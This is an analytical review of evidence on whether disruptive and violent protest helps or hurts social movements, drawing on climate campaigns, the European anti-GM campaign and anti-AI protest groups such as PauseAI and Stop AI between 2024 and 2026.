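| Campaign | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No armed group | 58 | 35 (60%) |
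| Armed group from within the campaign | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Separate armed group in the same country | 19 | 10 (53%) |

Overall, campaigns with an armed group succeeded 46% of the time, 14 points less often than the others. Chenoweth and Schock found that this difference was not statistically significant, either before or after they controlled for factors such as type of government and population size. This is weak evidence that armed groups have no effect, because 106 campaigns are too few to measure one precisely. A rough calculation from the table gives a 95% confidence interval from a 33-point decrease in the success rate to a 4-point increase, which is consistent with serious harm but makes a large average benefit unlikely.

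Chenoweth and Schock also found that campaigns with an armed group attracted about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one, after accounting for the country's population. Large campaigns succeeded more often, so an armed group may hurt a campaign by keeping ordinary people at home. They then looked for cases where the timing ruled out small crowds as the cause of the violence. Armed groups mostly hurt the failed uprising in Burma in 1988. They both helped and hurt in the Philippines between 1983 and 1986, and in the last decade of the struggle against apartheid in South Africa. Chenoweth and Schock conclude that large peaceful campaigns often succeed despite armed groups, "but seldom because of them".

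Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, think that such averages don't show the conditions in which violence helps. They argue that a government facing both a peaceful mass movement and a small terrorist group may prefer to make a deal with the peaceful movement before the violence grows. The deal is worth making only if the movement's leaders can stop their supporters from joining the terrorists. Violence should therefore help moderates with a central leadership and clear lines of authority, but do little for a loose network.

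The researchers tested this on 109 campaigns between 1946 and 2006, recording for each year whether the campaign won major concessions. They counted a year as having terrorism if groups with the same broad goal as the campaign carried out at least three attacks. Campaigns won major concessions in 46% of the years with terrorism and 36% of the years without it. But terrorism made little difference except for centrally led campaigns, which were considerably more likely to win concessions in years with terrorism. Central leadership brought no clear advantage without terrorism.

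In Thailand, for example, Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra called new elections after attacks in early 2006, saying that "ill-intentioned people" were trying to infiltrate the peaceful movement against him. The danger is that militants can displace moderates, as the Tamil Tigers did in Sri Lanka, where the moderate Tamil parties had weak leadership. A campaign that had begun peacefully became a civil war that lasted decades and ended in the government's victory.

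Belgioioso and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that violence can work through bargaining, as Gupta's model would allow. But the benefit depends on one combination of circumstances, and it disappeared when the researchers replaced terrorism with riots or with any violent radical flank. They interpret this as a sign that only organised violence makes a credible threat. The terrorism result could equally be a chance finding, since examining more combinations makes it more likely that one will stand out. They also found no case of a mainstream nonviolent organisation working with the terrorists, and they warn that encouraging violence would normally do a peaceful campaign more harm than good.

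The two datasets are consistent with each other if armed groups help a few tightly run campaigns and harm many others. Neither provides much guidance for a movement that wants a new law in a democracy, because all the campaigns in them tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break up a state, and most faced undemocratic governments.

### Disruption without violence

Most disruptive protest falls between a march and a riot, and researchers draw the boundaries in different places. *By Any Means Necessary*, a study of how Black and white Americans judge protests after a police killing, places tactics on a spectrum from marching with signs, through blocking traffic, to damaging property. *The activist's dilemma* classes both road blockades and vandalism as "extreme". Wasow's "nonviolent" category includes sit-ins and other illegal protests as well as lawful marches. The electoral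 gains he found therefore came from a mix of protests that included the kind of disruption critics warn against, although he did not measure the effect of sit-ins separately.

Whether onlookers see a protest as violent also depends partly on who is protesting. In experiments in the United States and Israel, people judged nonviolent resistance by ethnic minorities to be more violent, and more in need of policing, than identical resistance by members of the majority. Nonviolent protests by minorities can therefore provoke some of the same backlash as violent protests.

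Eric Shuman and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting the System Constructively*, tested whether peaceful rule-breaking has an advantage over lawful and violent protest. They argue that protest wins concessions when it puts pressure on a powerful group and also convinces its members that the protesters mean well. Lawful marches often apply too little pressure, and violence destroys trust in the protesters' intentions. Peaceful rule-breaking that does both, as an unlawful sit-in can, is what the researchers call constructive disruption.

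Their five studies involved 3,650 people in several countries and conflicts. In the first three, they compared reactions to inaction, lawful protest, peaceful rule-breaking and violence. Among people most resistant to change, peaceful rule-breaking raised support for concessions to a disadvantaged group the most. It had no such advantage among people already open to change. In the third study, the gain appeared to come from combining disruption with good intentions, as the theory predicts. The other two studies looked at real protests. People who considered a protest constructively disruptive were also more supportive of it, but their prior sympathy could explain that.

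This can be true even though Feinberg and colleagues found that extreme tactics lost support among people of every political persuasion, because the two teams asked different questions. Feinberg's team asked participants whether they supported a movement, while Shuman's asked what their own group should concede. Someone can dislike protesters who block a road and still think their group should settle with them. Shuman's protesters also belonged to a group with a grievance against the participants' group. Climate activists mostly demand action on behalf of everyone, so it is less clear who would have to concede what to whom.

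### Who bears the cost

A protest can obstruct the people a movement holds responsible or uninvolved passers-by. Defenders of disruption often say that obstructing those held responsible loses a movement less support because the reason for it is easy to see. The lunch-counter sit-ins had this advantage, since the students sat at the counters whose rules they wanted to change and the owners could end the disruption by serving them. Wasow cites the political scientist Joseph Luders, who explains differences in the civil rights movement's local success by the kinds of cost that protesters imposed on businesses and politicians.

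The survey experiments give less reason to think that targeting those responsible prevents backlash. Feinberg and colleagues' anti-abortion and anti-Trump protesters obstructed their opponents rather than bystanders, yet both groups lost support on their own side. The KFC blockades did poorly in Social Change Lab's experiment, although KFC sells the meat that the activists object to. The customers stuck in the queue may have seemed more like bystanders than culprits.

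Two comparisons from real campaigns suggest the opposite. In Germany, concern about climate change rose after confrontational protests, mostly at coal mines, power plants or forests, but support for the climate movement fell during Last Generation's road blockades. In Britain, willingness to act on climate change rose while Just Stop Oil was blockading oil depots in April 2022, but the M25 study found no similar rise for Friends of the Earth after the motorway protests that November.

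Neither comparison is close to a fair test. One German figure measures concern and the other measures support for a movement, and energy prices rose sharply between the two measurements. The British rise was statistically fragile, and the two surveys asked about different kinds of action. The French experiment included both an office occupation and a blockade of public transport, but these differ in many ways besides their target.

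A better experiment would vary only whom the protest disrupts. Participants would read about the same 20 people sitting down for the same three hours, either across the gate of an oil refinery or across a commuter road. If support for the group and its cause fell less in the refinery version, organisers would have good reason to change their targets. A third version, in which the blockade stopped refinery workers from going home, would show whether people distinguish between a company and its staff.

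Even a clear result would leave organisers with a difficult choice, because a well-chosen target may attract little attention. The oil depot blockades drew far fewer Google searches than Extinction Rebellion's blockade of central London, although the war in Ukraine may explain part of the gap. Blocking a refinery gate inconveniences few voters and gives reporters little reason to travel. The organisers of the Selma marches faced this problem less, because the town was close to the television stations in Montgomery and they expected a dramatic police response.

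## How governments, courts and companies respond to disruption

Opinion surveys don't capture many of the gains and losses a protest can bring. A minister can adopt the protesters' demand without crediting them, or ask Parliament for powers to jail them. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) therefore separates a protest's effect on the policy it demands from its effect on the freedom to protest. The two effects can go in opposite directions.

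### Insulate Britain and the money for home insulation

In September 2021 a new group called Insulate Britain began blocking the M25 and other major roads. According to The Week's *Insulate Britain*, the group wanted the government to pay for insulating all social housing by 2025 and to produce, within four months, a national plan to cover every home by 2030.

Property Week, a trade magazine, reported a YouGov poll in which 72% of the public opposed the group's blockades after three weeks, up 13 points since they began. An organiser told Earthbound Report (2022), an environmental blog, that even the most negative coverage forced the issue onto the agenda.

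The organiser was probably right about attention, since Berglund and colleagues accept that Insulate Britain increased coverage of home insulation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports Social Change Lab's stronger claim that moderate groups working on insulation then gained traction and won policy changes. That would be a positive radical flank effect, but the article gives no figures for it.

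In February 2022 Insulate Britain announced that its campaign had "failed", according to The Manc, a Manchester news site. Nine months later the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised £6 billion for energy efficiency from 2025, and the group called this a win for civil resistance. Elton (2022), in *UK government announces funds to insulate homes*, quotes Extinction Rebellion's view that the money "would not be there at all" without the people who had gone to prison. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* also credits Insulate Britain with pushing insulation to the top of the political conversation, but the fund had given the group its seed money.

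Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices soared between the admission of failure and Hunt's announcement. High energy bills gave Hunt good reason to insulate homes, whether or not protesters had blocked the M25. The government's own climate advisers had also called for an urgent programme of loft and wall insulation the week before his announcement.

British governments had also paid for insulation before, without any blockades. According to UKERC, a British energy research centre, energy suppliers installed several million loft and cavity wall measures between 2008 and 2012 to meet government obligations. Installations then fell sharply, and later schemes started and stopped. A new round of funding in 2022 therefore fits a pattern that predates the blockades.

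The policy also fell far short of the demand. Government schemes improved around 150,000 homes in 2021. At that rate, reaching all 29 million would take more than 190 years. Hunt's money was due to start in 2025, the year by which Insulate Britain had wanted all social housing insulated, and Friends of the Earth accused him of "kicking the can down the road". In January 2026 a Labour government published a larger plan. According to Carbon Brief's *What UK's 'warm homes plan' means for climate change and energy bills* (2026), it provides £15 billion in grants and loans for up to 5 million households by 2030, about one home in six. The money also covers heat pumps and solar panels.

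The best argument that the protests helped is that they made the public familiar with insulation just before gas prices made it urgent. Press coverage from January 2022, after the blockades and before the invasion of Ukraine, would help to test this. If mentions of insulation had fallen back to their summer 2021 level by then, the blockades probably contributed little to the November 2022 decision.

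### Just Stop Oil's claim to have won

Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, and held its last one on 26 April. It said that its demand for no new oil and gas licences was now government policy. Hames (2025), in *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?*, quotes the group calling itself "one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history".

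The obvious rival explanation is the change of government. Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising to issue no new oil and gas licences, while the Conservatives had defended them. Just Stop Oil deserves credit only if it influenced Labour's promise or helped Labour win. Labour's leaders tried hard to avoid any connection with the group. Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves, later prime minister and chancellor, had both called it "pathetic".

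Press coverage offers some evidence that Just Stop Oil put oil and gas licences on the agenda. Berglund and colleagues counted 106 British newspaper articles that mentioned the licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August. The increase followed a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil, sometimes with a slight lag. But the two main parties took opposing positions on licences in the same months, which would have produced headlines anyway, and only about 14% of articles about Just Stop Oil mentioned licences. In a small survey that July, 83% of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand accurately.

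Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil helped make licences a political issue, but that nobody can say whether any party would have taken a different position without it.

Publicity around Just Stop Oil gave ministers a convenient opponent. Grant Shapps, then the Conservative energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" while arguing for new oil and gas licences. Some campaigners told Hames that the group's belligerence later made it harder for Ed Miliband, Labour's energy secretary, to act. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science in Oxford, who studied climate movements and parliamentary debate, warn that movements need to answer their opponents' narratives to prevent policy paralysis.

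The victory was also incomplete. When Just Stop Oil made its announcement, Labour had not yet kept its promise, according to Robert Palmer of the campaign group Uplift. Ministers still had to decide whether to block the Rosebank oil field and the Jackdaw gas field. Companies can keep drilling under licences they already hold, so a ban on new licences does not by itself stop new production.

### How legislators respond

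Parliament came closest to a direct concession after Extinction Rebellion's blockades of London in April 2019. Within weeks, MPs endorsed a Labour motion to declare a climate emergency, which was one of the group's three demands, according to Quartz's *Extinction Rebellion succeeded where most climate protests fail*. Jeremy Corbyn, then Labour's leader, referred to an "unprecedented upsurge of climate activism" when he introduced the motion. The timing and Corbyn's words make it likely that the protests influenced the motion, but it did not oblige the government to do anything.

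More systematic evidence comes from the school strikes of the same period. Researchers collected about 2.4 million tweets from 553 British MPs between the elections of 2017 and 2019, along with their speeches in Parliament. They checked whether MPs talked more about the climate just after a strike in their constituency. MPs were slightly more likely to tweet about the climate, but no more likely to raise it in Parliament.

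Tweeting takes an MP almost no effort, so this is a very weak response, and the researchers had chosen Britain as a place where they were most likely to find one. MPs as a whole spoke about the climate more and more over the period, though, and a comparison between constituencies could miss any part of that national rise that the strikes caused. Most school strikes were ordinary demonstrations, so the result is weak evidence of how MPs react to blockades.

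Berglund and colleagues cite studies of the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements which found that protest rarely changed policy without favourable public opinion and political allies, but could contribute when it had both. In *Insulate Britain*, an earlier University of Bristol article, Berglund reported that strikes, sit-ins, occupations and blockades had achieved some success more often than marches or petitions over the previous decade. This may partly reflect who uses these tactics. Strikers can cost their employer money every day, while people usually sign petitions because they have no such leverage.

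### Prison sentences and new protest laws

Governments have responded to disruptive protest more quickly and clearly through the criminal law. By early 2022, police had made more than 850 arrests at Insulate Britain's protests, and courts had jailed 10 activists. According to The Independent's *Could the policing bill stifle Insulate Britain and other disruptive climate protests?*, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, wanted powers to "insulate them snugly in prison". His government proposed tougher sentences for blocking motorways and powers for police to search people at protests without suspicion.

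The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 made it a statutory offence to cause a public nuisance intentionally or recklessly. The Public Order Act 2023 widened the definition of "serious disruption". In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years each in prison. By early 2025, before any appeals, 16 nonviolent activists had received prison sentences totalling 41 years, an average of about two and a half years each.

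Two people who took part in the M25 gantry protests avoided prison with suspended sentences after promising not to take part in illegal protest, according to Just Stop Oil.

Politicians and commentators cited Just Stop Oil's tactics in arguing for wider police and court powers. Berglund and colleagues point out that the public already favoured tougher laws before the group became known. In a February 2022 YouGov survey, 63% supported criminalising tactics such as road-blocking. But Insulate Britain had blocked motorways the previous autumn, so the poll cannot show what people would have wanted without disruption.

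Public attitudes to punishing protesters seem to depend on which protesters people have in mind. Only 29% chose prison in the University of Bristol's 2023 poll, where the question about punishment came before any mention of Just Stop Oil. In a 2024 survey, a majority welcomed the sentences that Just Stop Oil members had received. The questions differed in other ways, but governments can probably defend harsh treatment more easily when the group is unpopular.

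The sentences did reduce participation. Hames heard from inside Just Stop Oil that recruitment became difficult once jail was a real prospect, which may explain the group's closure just as well as its claim of victory. But people who give up on public protest do not necessarily become moderates. Shut the System, a group that cut internet cables at insurers' offices, told Hames that the law was forcing protest underground. Young activists told a researcher writing in The Conversation that tougher laws could make them more radical. Harsh sentences might therefore leave a smaller radical flank that does more damage and never faces a court. That would hurt moderates' reputation more than protesters who sit in the road and wait for the police.

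### What repression costs moderate groups

Moderate groups can suffer from these laws even if they never break them. For *It's Not Just Structural* (2025), Saunders, Nadel and Walley interviewed 49 British environmental campaigners between 2022 and 2024 and surveyed 66 organisations in London. Saunders had done similar research in 2002 and 2003, so they could compare the two periods. Nadel is interim director of Social Change Lab.

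Several interviewees described a chilling effect. One said the whole sector felt restrained in what it could say. Another said the law had made slow marches unlawful, although protesters had used them to avoid breaking it. Staff at some large organisations were keeping their distance from direct action to protect their standing. An employee of one charity described "shifting ourselves away" from radical groups to win conservative support, and another interviewee thought the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds was wary of encouraging its supporters to attend Extinction Rebellion events.

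Established groups also have more to lose in court than loose groups of protesters with no assets. In the early 1990s, Friends of the Earth joined direct action against a motorway through Twyford Down, in southern England. It withdrew when legal action threatened its finances, and therefore all its other campaigns.

Yet Saunders and colleagues found more cooperation between moderates and radicals than 21 years earlier. They classed organisations as insiders, which only advise government and do media work; outsiders, which use tactics such as boycotts and blockades and do not advise government; and "thresholders", which use a wide range of tactics and may advise government. In 2023–24, 5% of thresholders' links went to outsiders, up from 2%. Insiders and outsiders now also had direct links.

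These network figures are uncertain. The 5% is four links out of 78, only one insider organisation named any partners, and fewer than a third of the groups that the team approached replied. The average number of links per organisation fell by about half between the two surveys, so the movement may have become less connected even as a few new links crossed the old divide.

The interviews are stronger evidence of a change in attitude. Campaigners were more willing to distance themselves from radicals in 2002–03, when more of them had friendly relations with the government. By 2023, many thought ministers would do little regardless of what campaigners said, so they had less to lose by being associated with radicals. Saunders and colleagues attribute the change to this political climate and the urgency of climate change, rather than to radical protest alone. Gupta's bargaining model predicts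 this change when moderates expect no concessions.

Repression therefore burdens moderates, but it seems to divide them. Some organisations moved further from direct action after the new laws, while others, including Greenpeace, publicly defended the right to take part in it. The evidence is mainly what campaigners said, so it is a better guide to how constrained they felt than to which campaigns they dropped.

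### The European campaign against genetically modified crops

European protesters had more success against genetically modified crops. Few Europeans knew of the technology in the mid-1980s. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

This change began with events that activists did not cause. GM crops began arriving in Europe in March 1996, during the alarm over mad cow disease, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with GM food, but newspaper coverage of the crops increased and became more hostile. Campaigners were ready to use the attention. They staged small, theatrical protests, blocked ships carrying GM crops and destroyed fields where companies were testing them.

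Friends of the Earth and other groups pressured supermarkets through leaflets and the press. The British frozen-food chain Iceland dropped genetically modified (GM) ingredients in March 1998, and Europe's other major supermarkets had followed by the spring of 1999. Supermarkets could do this at little cost because GM ingredients offered their customers little and conventional ones were easy to buy. Monsanto, the American company that led the industry, could not concede without giving up its product, and spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998.

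The campaign also had allies in the Green parties that sat in several national governments. Individual countries began to ban GM crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new ones, which started a moratorium that lasted several years. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

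Destroying GM test fields attracted attention and also imposed a direct cost. Security for one British trial of GM wheat cost an extra £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although companies also had less reason to test crops they could no longer expect to sell. Radical anti-GM groups kept their ties with mainstream organisations, unlike many British climate groups after 2022. Courts acquitted many of the people who destroyed crops.

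It is still unclear how much difference the protests made. The five countries that blocked new approvals had been especially hostile to GM crops before the campaign took off, and might have blocked them anyway. The campaign restrained GM crops only in Europe, while farmers elsewhere planted more of them.

The conditions that helped the campaign against GM crops are uncommon in other technology industries. GM seed companies depended on supermarkets that could do without them, and a few national governments could stop approvals across a continent. A company that sells a popular product directly to its users, as many AI companies do, has no intermediary that protesters can easily persuade to drop the product.

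### When companies give way

There is little direct evidence that companies have given way to disruptive protest, and some of it comes from the protesters themselves. Shut the System told Hames that companies had responded to its demands "overnight", but did not name any. Companies also have an incentive to deny that sabotage changed their decisions, since admitting it would invite more.

Pressure from a company's own staff is easier to trace. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. The programme became public knowledge in March, and in June Google said it would not renew its contract. The signatories had not blocked a road or broken a law, but Google needed its engineers more than that contract. The Defense Department continued the programme with other contractors.

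## Disruptive AI protest and the public response, 2024 to 2026

Campaigners against AI companies have copied many of the climate movement's tactics, but with far fewer people. Extinction Rebellion's blockades of London in 2019 led to more than 1,000 arrests. The biggest of the 2026 marches on San Francisco's AI companies drew between 200 and 400 people.

### The groups and their rules

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), he took the name from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published two months earlier. The institute is now the group's largest single funder. PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most capable AI systems. It has many local chapters and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore runs. PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence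 and requires members to obey the law.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched Stop AI in 2024 after splitting from PauseAI. They wanted to use civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". Stop AI demands a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and on anything more capable. Its members block office entrances and chain doors shut, and they say they are strictly nonviolent.

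Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, leads a third group, Stop the AI Race, which organises marches. According to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), its single demand is that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier model development if every other major company credibly does the same. QuitGPT, another anti-AI organisation, helped organise an illegal occupation in August 2026 with the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group.

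Stop AI is the radical flank in both tactics and demands. Whether PauseAI counts as moderate depends on the comparison. Farahn Morgan (2026), who spent time with Stop AI's members, notes that people worried about AI safety have traditionally worked with the companies, research centres and think tanks. PauseAI pickets offices, so it looks radical compared with a think tank but moderate compared with Stop AI, whose members have padlocked them.

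### Blockades and occupations

On Saturday 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI employees called the police, who told the protesters they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, and officers cut the chain. The blockade probably disrupted little of OpenAI's work because it took place on a weekend. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests, although the group had said that at least six people would risk arrest. Some protesters also called for further investigation into the death of a former OpenAI employee, and KTVU gave this about as much space as the demand for a ban on AGI.

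More than a year later, a jury convicted one of the protesters, a retired teacher in her late sixties named Wynd Kaufmyn, of four misdemeanours. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) lists them as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. District attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end".

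The judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, which credits reduced to seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could settle her fines with 128 hours of community service. She began her term on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes hers as the first reported jail sentence linked to an anti-AI protest. Officers had booked Reichstadter, another Stop AI member, into the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI.

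Kaufmyn had argued necessity, the defence that someone may break a law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her about the difficulty of guaranteeing that future systems will be safe. Stop AI had looked forward to the trial as the first time a jury of ordinary people would consider whether AI threatens humanity with extinction. According to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, the jury rejected the defence. The verdict is weak evidence of what the jurors thought of AI, because a juror applying the law to the padlocking of a door could have believed everything Russell said and still convicted.

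Kaufmyn's sentence was far milder than the years in prison that Just Stop Oil activists received in Britain, but their prosecution concerned disruption to a motorway, while hers concerned a single building. Her case is better evidence of how courts treat a small trespass than of how they would treat a large campaign.

By the time of her sentencing, Stop AI was turning its attention from company executives to San Francisco's elected supervisors. Kaufmyn said it was up to the supervisors to stop the companies, though it is unclear what a city could do about the training of AI models. About 20 people attended the press conference where the group announced her sentence. Gazetteer SF judged that Stop AI had struggled to gain traction in the city despite growing outcry over data centres and the risks of AI.

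A different coalition staged the next notable occupation on 10 August 2026, when more than 30 student activists entered the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, describes the action as one of many that the Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT planned across more than 20 states that month to make politicians break with big technology companies. The organiser Wilkins quotes spoke of jobs, drinking water and the industry's spending on elections. She did not mention the loss of human control over advanced AI systems, which is the main concern of Stop AI and PauseAI.

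On 19 November 2026, the day of its stock market debut, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced both a lawful rally and a blockade. More than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Later that day, Stop AI members blocked the entrance and police arrested about four of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*.

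That sequence resembles Simpson and colleagues' experiments on contrast, and in principle it could have helped or hurt the rally's organisers. Katsuyama's (2026) local television report, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, described the day as a protest by AI researchers and community members, under a photograph whose file name refers to the arrests. A viewer could easily have mistaken the two events for one.

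### Hunger strikes and marches

Hunger strikes are radical but not disruptive as defined here, because they obstruct nobody. On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, who had already left Stop AI, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters and stopped eating. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. A few days after he started, Trazzi began a hunger strike outside the London headquarters of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Morgan reports that Business Insider, Futurism, The Verge and other outlets covered the strikes, but reports no response from either company.

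The strikes did give Trazzi a public profile, which he used to organise marches with a milder demand. Stop the AI Race's website cites a January 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when a journalist asked him about a collective pause. This was at most a verbal concession, and no evidence links it to a hunger strike that had ended months earlier.

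In late November 2026 Elliot Callender began another strike outside Anthropic, and a second protester joined him. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days. He also asked Californians to press their governor for a legislative session on recursive self-improvement, which could lead to policy even if Anthropic did not give way.

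Marches drew more people. In Britain, Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, promoted a new group, Pull the Plug. The group called a march on OpenAI's London offices for late February 2026 and billed it as the country's first march against AI. Turnout is better documented for the San Francisco events.

| Date in 2026 | Event in San Francisco | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| March | March from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200 |
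| 11 July | March to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | More than 200, or about 400 |
| 17 September | March from OpenAI to City Hall | Dozens |
| 20 October | Rally at OpenAI during a national walkout | About two dozen |
| 19 November | Rally at Anthropic | More than 100 |

The March figure is Trazzi's own, and he called the event the biggest AI safety protest in American history. For July, Financial Express reported about 400 people, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* gave the lower number. Because counts of a single event differ this much, the table supports no claim about growth except that turnout did not rise steadily as public worry about AI increased.

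The September march passed Dreamforce, a technology conference that had brought about 43,000 people to the city. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reports that the marchers asked the mayor and supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency and called on employees to leave the two companies. The appeal to employees had a precedent in the staff pressure that preceded Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who attended the November rally, doubted that demonstrations would influence many of Anthropic's workers, whom he thought too accepting of the company's approach.

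Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions had launched in August, organised the October walkout. It held rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development until Congress regulates it. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), the signs outside OpenAI included "Water For People, Not Data Centers". An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke there. Stop AI had broadened its message too. Its early banners said that AI would kill everyone, but by early 2026 Kaufmyn was describing a "big-tent" campaign that also covered job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

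### The OpenAI lockdown and the attack on Sam Altman's home

This broader message caused a dispute within Stop AI. In November 2025 Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting, apparently because he thought the group was abandoning its warnings of extinction. He came back and asked for access to the group's money. When its new leader, Matthew Hall, refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. According to Hall, Kirchner also said "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared.

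OpenAI then told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman reports that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Morgan reports instead that a Stop AI member called the police as a precaution and that the group knew of no specific threat. Nobody attacked the offices. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

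On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20. Prosecutors allege that he meant to kill Altman and that, after the attack, he went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn it down. According to the federal complaint, as summarised in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he was carrying a manifesto against AI that named other executives. A Substack newsletter that reporters attribute to him predicted that AI would cause human extinction. Two days after the firebombing, two other people allegedly shot at the house from a car, though it is unclear whether they were targeting Altman.

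Reporters soon linked Moreno-Gama to both protest groups. He had joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, an online chat service, about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) counts 34 messages from him. The group said that none explicitly called for violence, but that its moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. In December 2025 he wrote that "it's time to actually act". PauseAI says that he held no role, attended no events and joined no campaigns. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

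Stop AI said he had joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both accounts come from groups with an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, but the messages would disprove either account if it were false.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating people who want to regulate technology with people who want to destroy it. He thought it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. The known facts fit either view. Moreno-Gama spent time in these forums and shared their fear of extinction, but he could have picked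 up that fear from books, podcasts or the AI companies' own statements.

PauseAI and Stop AI reply that organised protest prevents violence by giving frightened people something peaceful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising "all the more important". The two known cases fit this argument poorly, since Kirchner had helped to found a nonviolent group and Moreno-Gama had come across two. But news reports would not cover someone whom a march had dissuaded from violence, so these cases cannot show how often protest prevents it.

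The attack clearly took up the lawful wing's time and hurt its reputation. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the firebomb. PauseAI complained that a handful of commentators were using the attack to portray the whole movement as extremist. Some Stop AI members worried about being associated with it. As theories of assimilation predict, the radicals' reputation spread to groups that had rejected their methods, although neither PauseAI nor Stop AI had anything to do with the attack. Records of PauseAI's donations and new members for the spring of 2026 would show whether the damage went beyond bad publicity.

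Altman's public reply was fairly conciliatory. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and he supported new policy to help people through a difficult economic transition. He also asked for a good-faith debate and for everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". That request applies to much more than firebombs, because groups that warn of extinction can hardly tone down their rhetoric without changing their message.

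### Local opposition to data centres

Residents who oppose AI data centres have a more conventional form of power, because councils have to approve these projects and voters can remove councillors. In April 2026, people in a town of 12,000 near St Louis voted out every incumbent on the ballot for the town council, about a week after the council approved a data centre. This is the clearest case in Quiroz-Gutierrez's account of opponents getting a result. The vote punished the councillors and gave others a reason to hesitate, but new councillors may be unable to cancel a project their predecessors approved.

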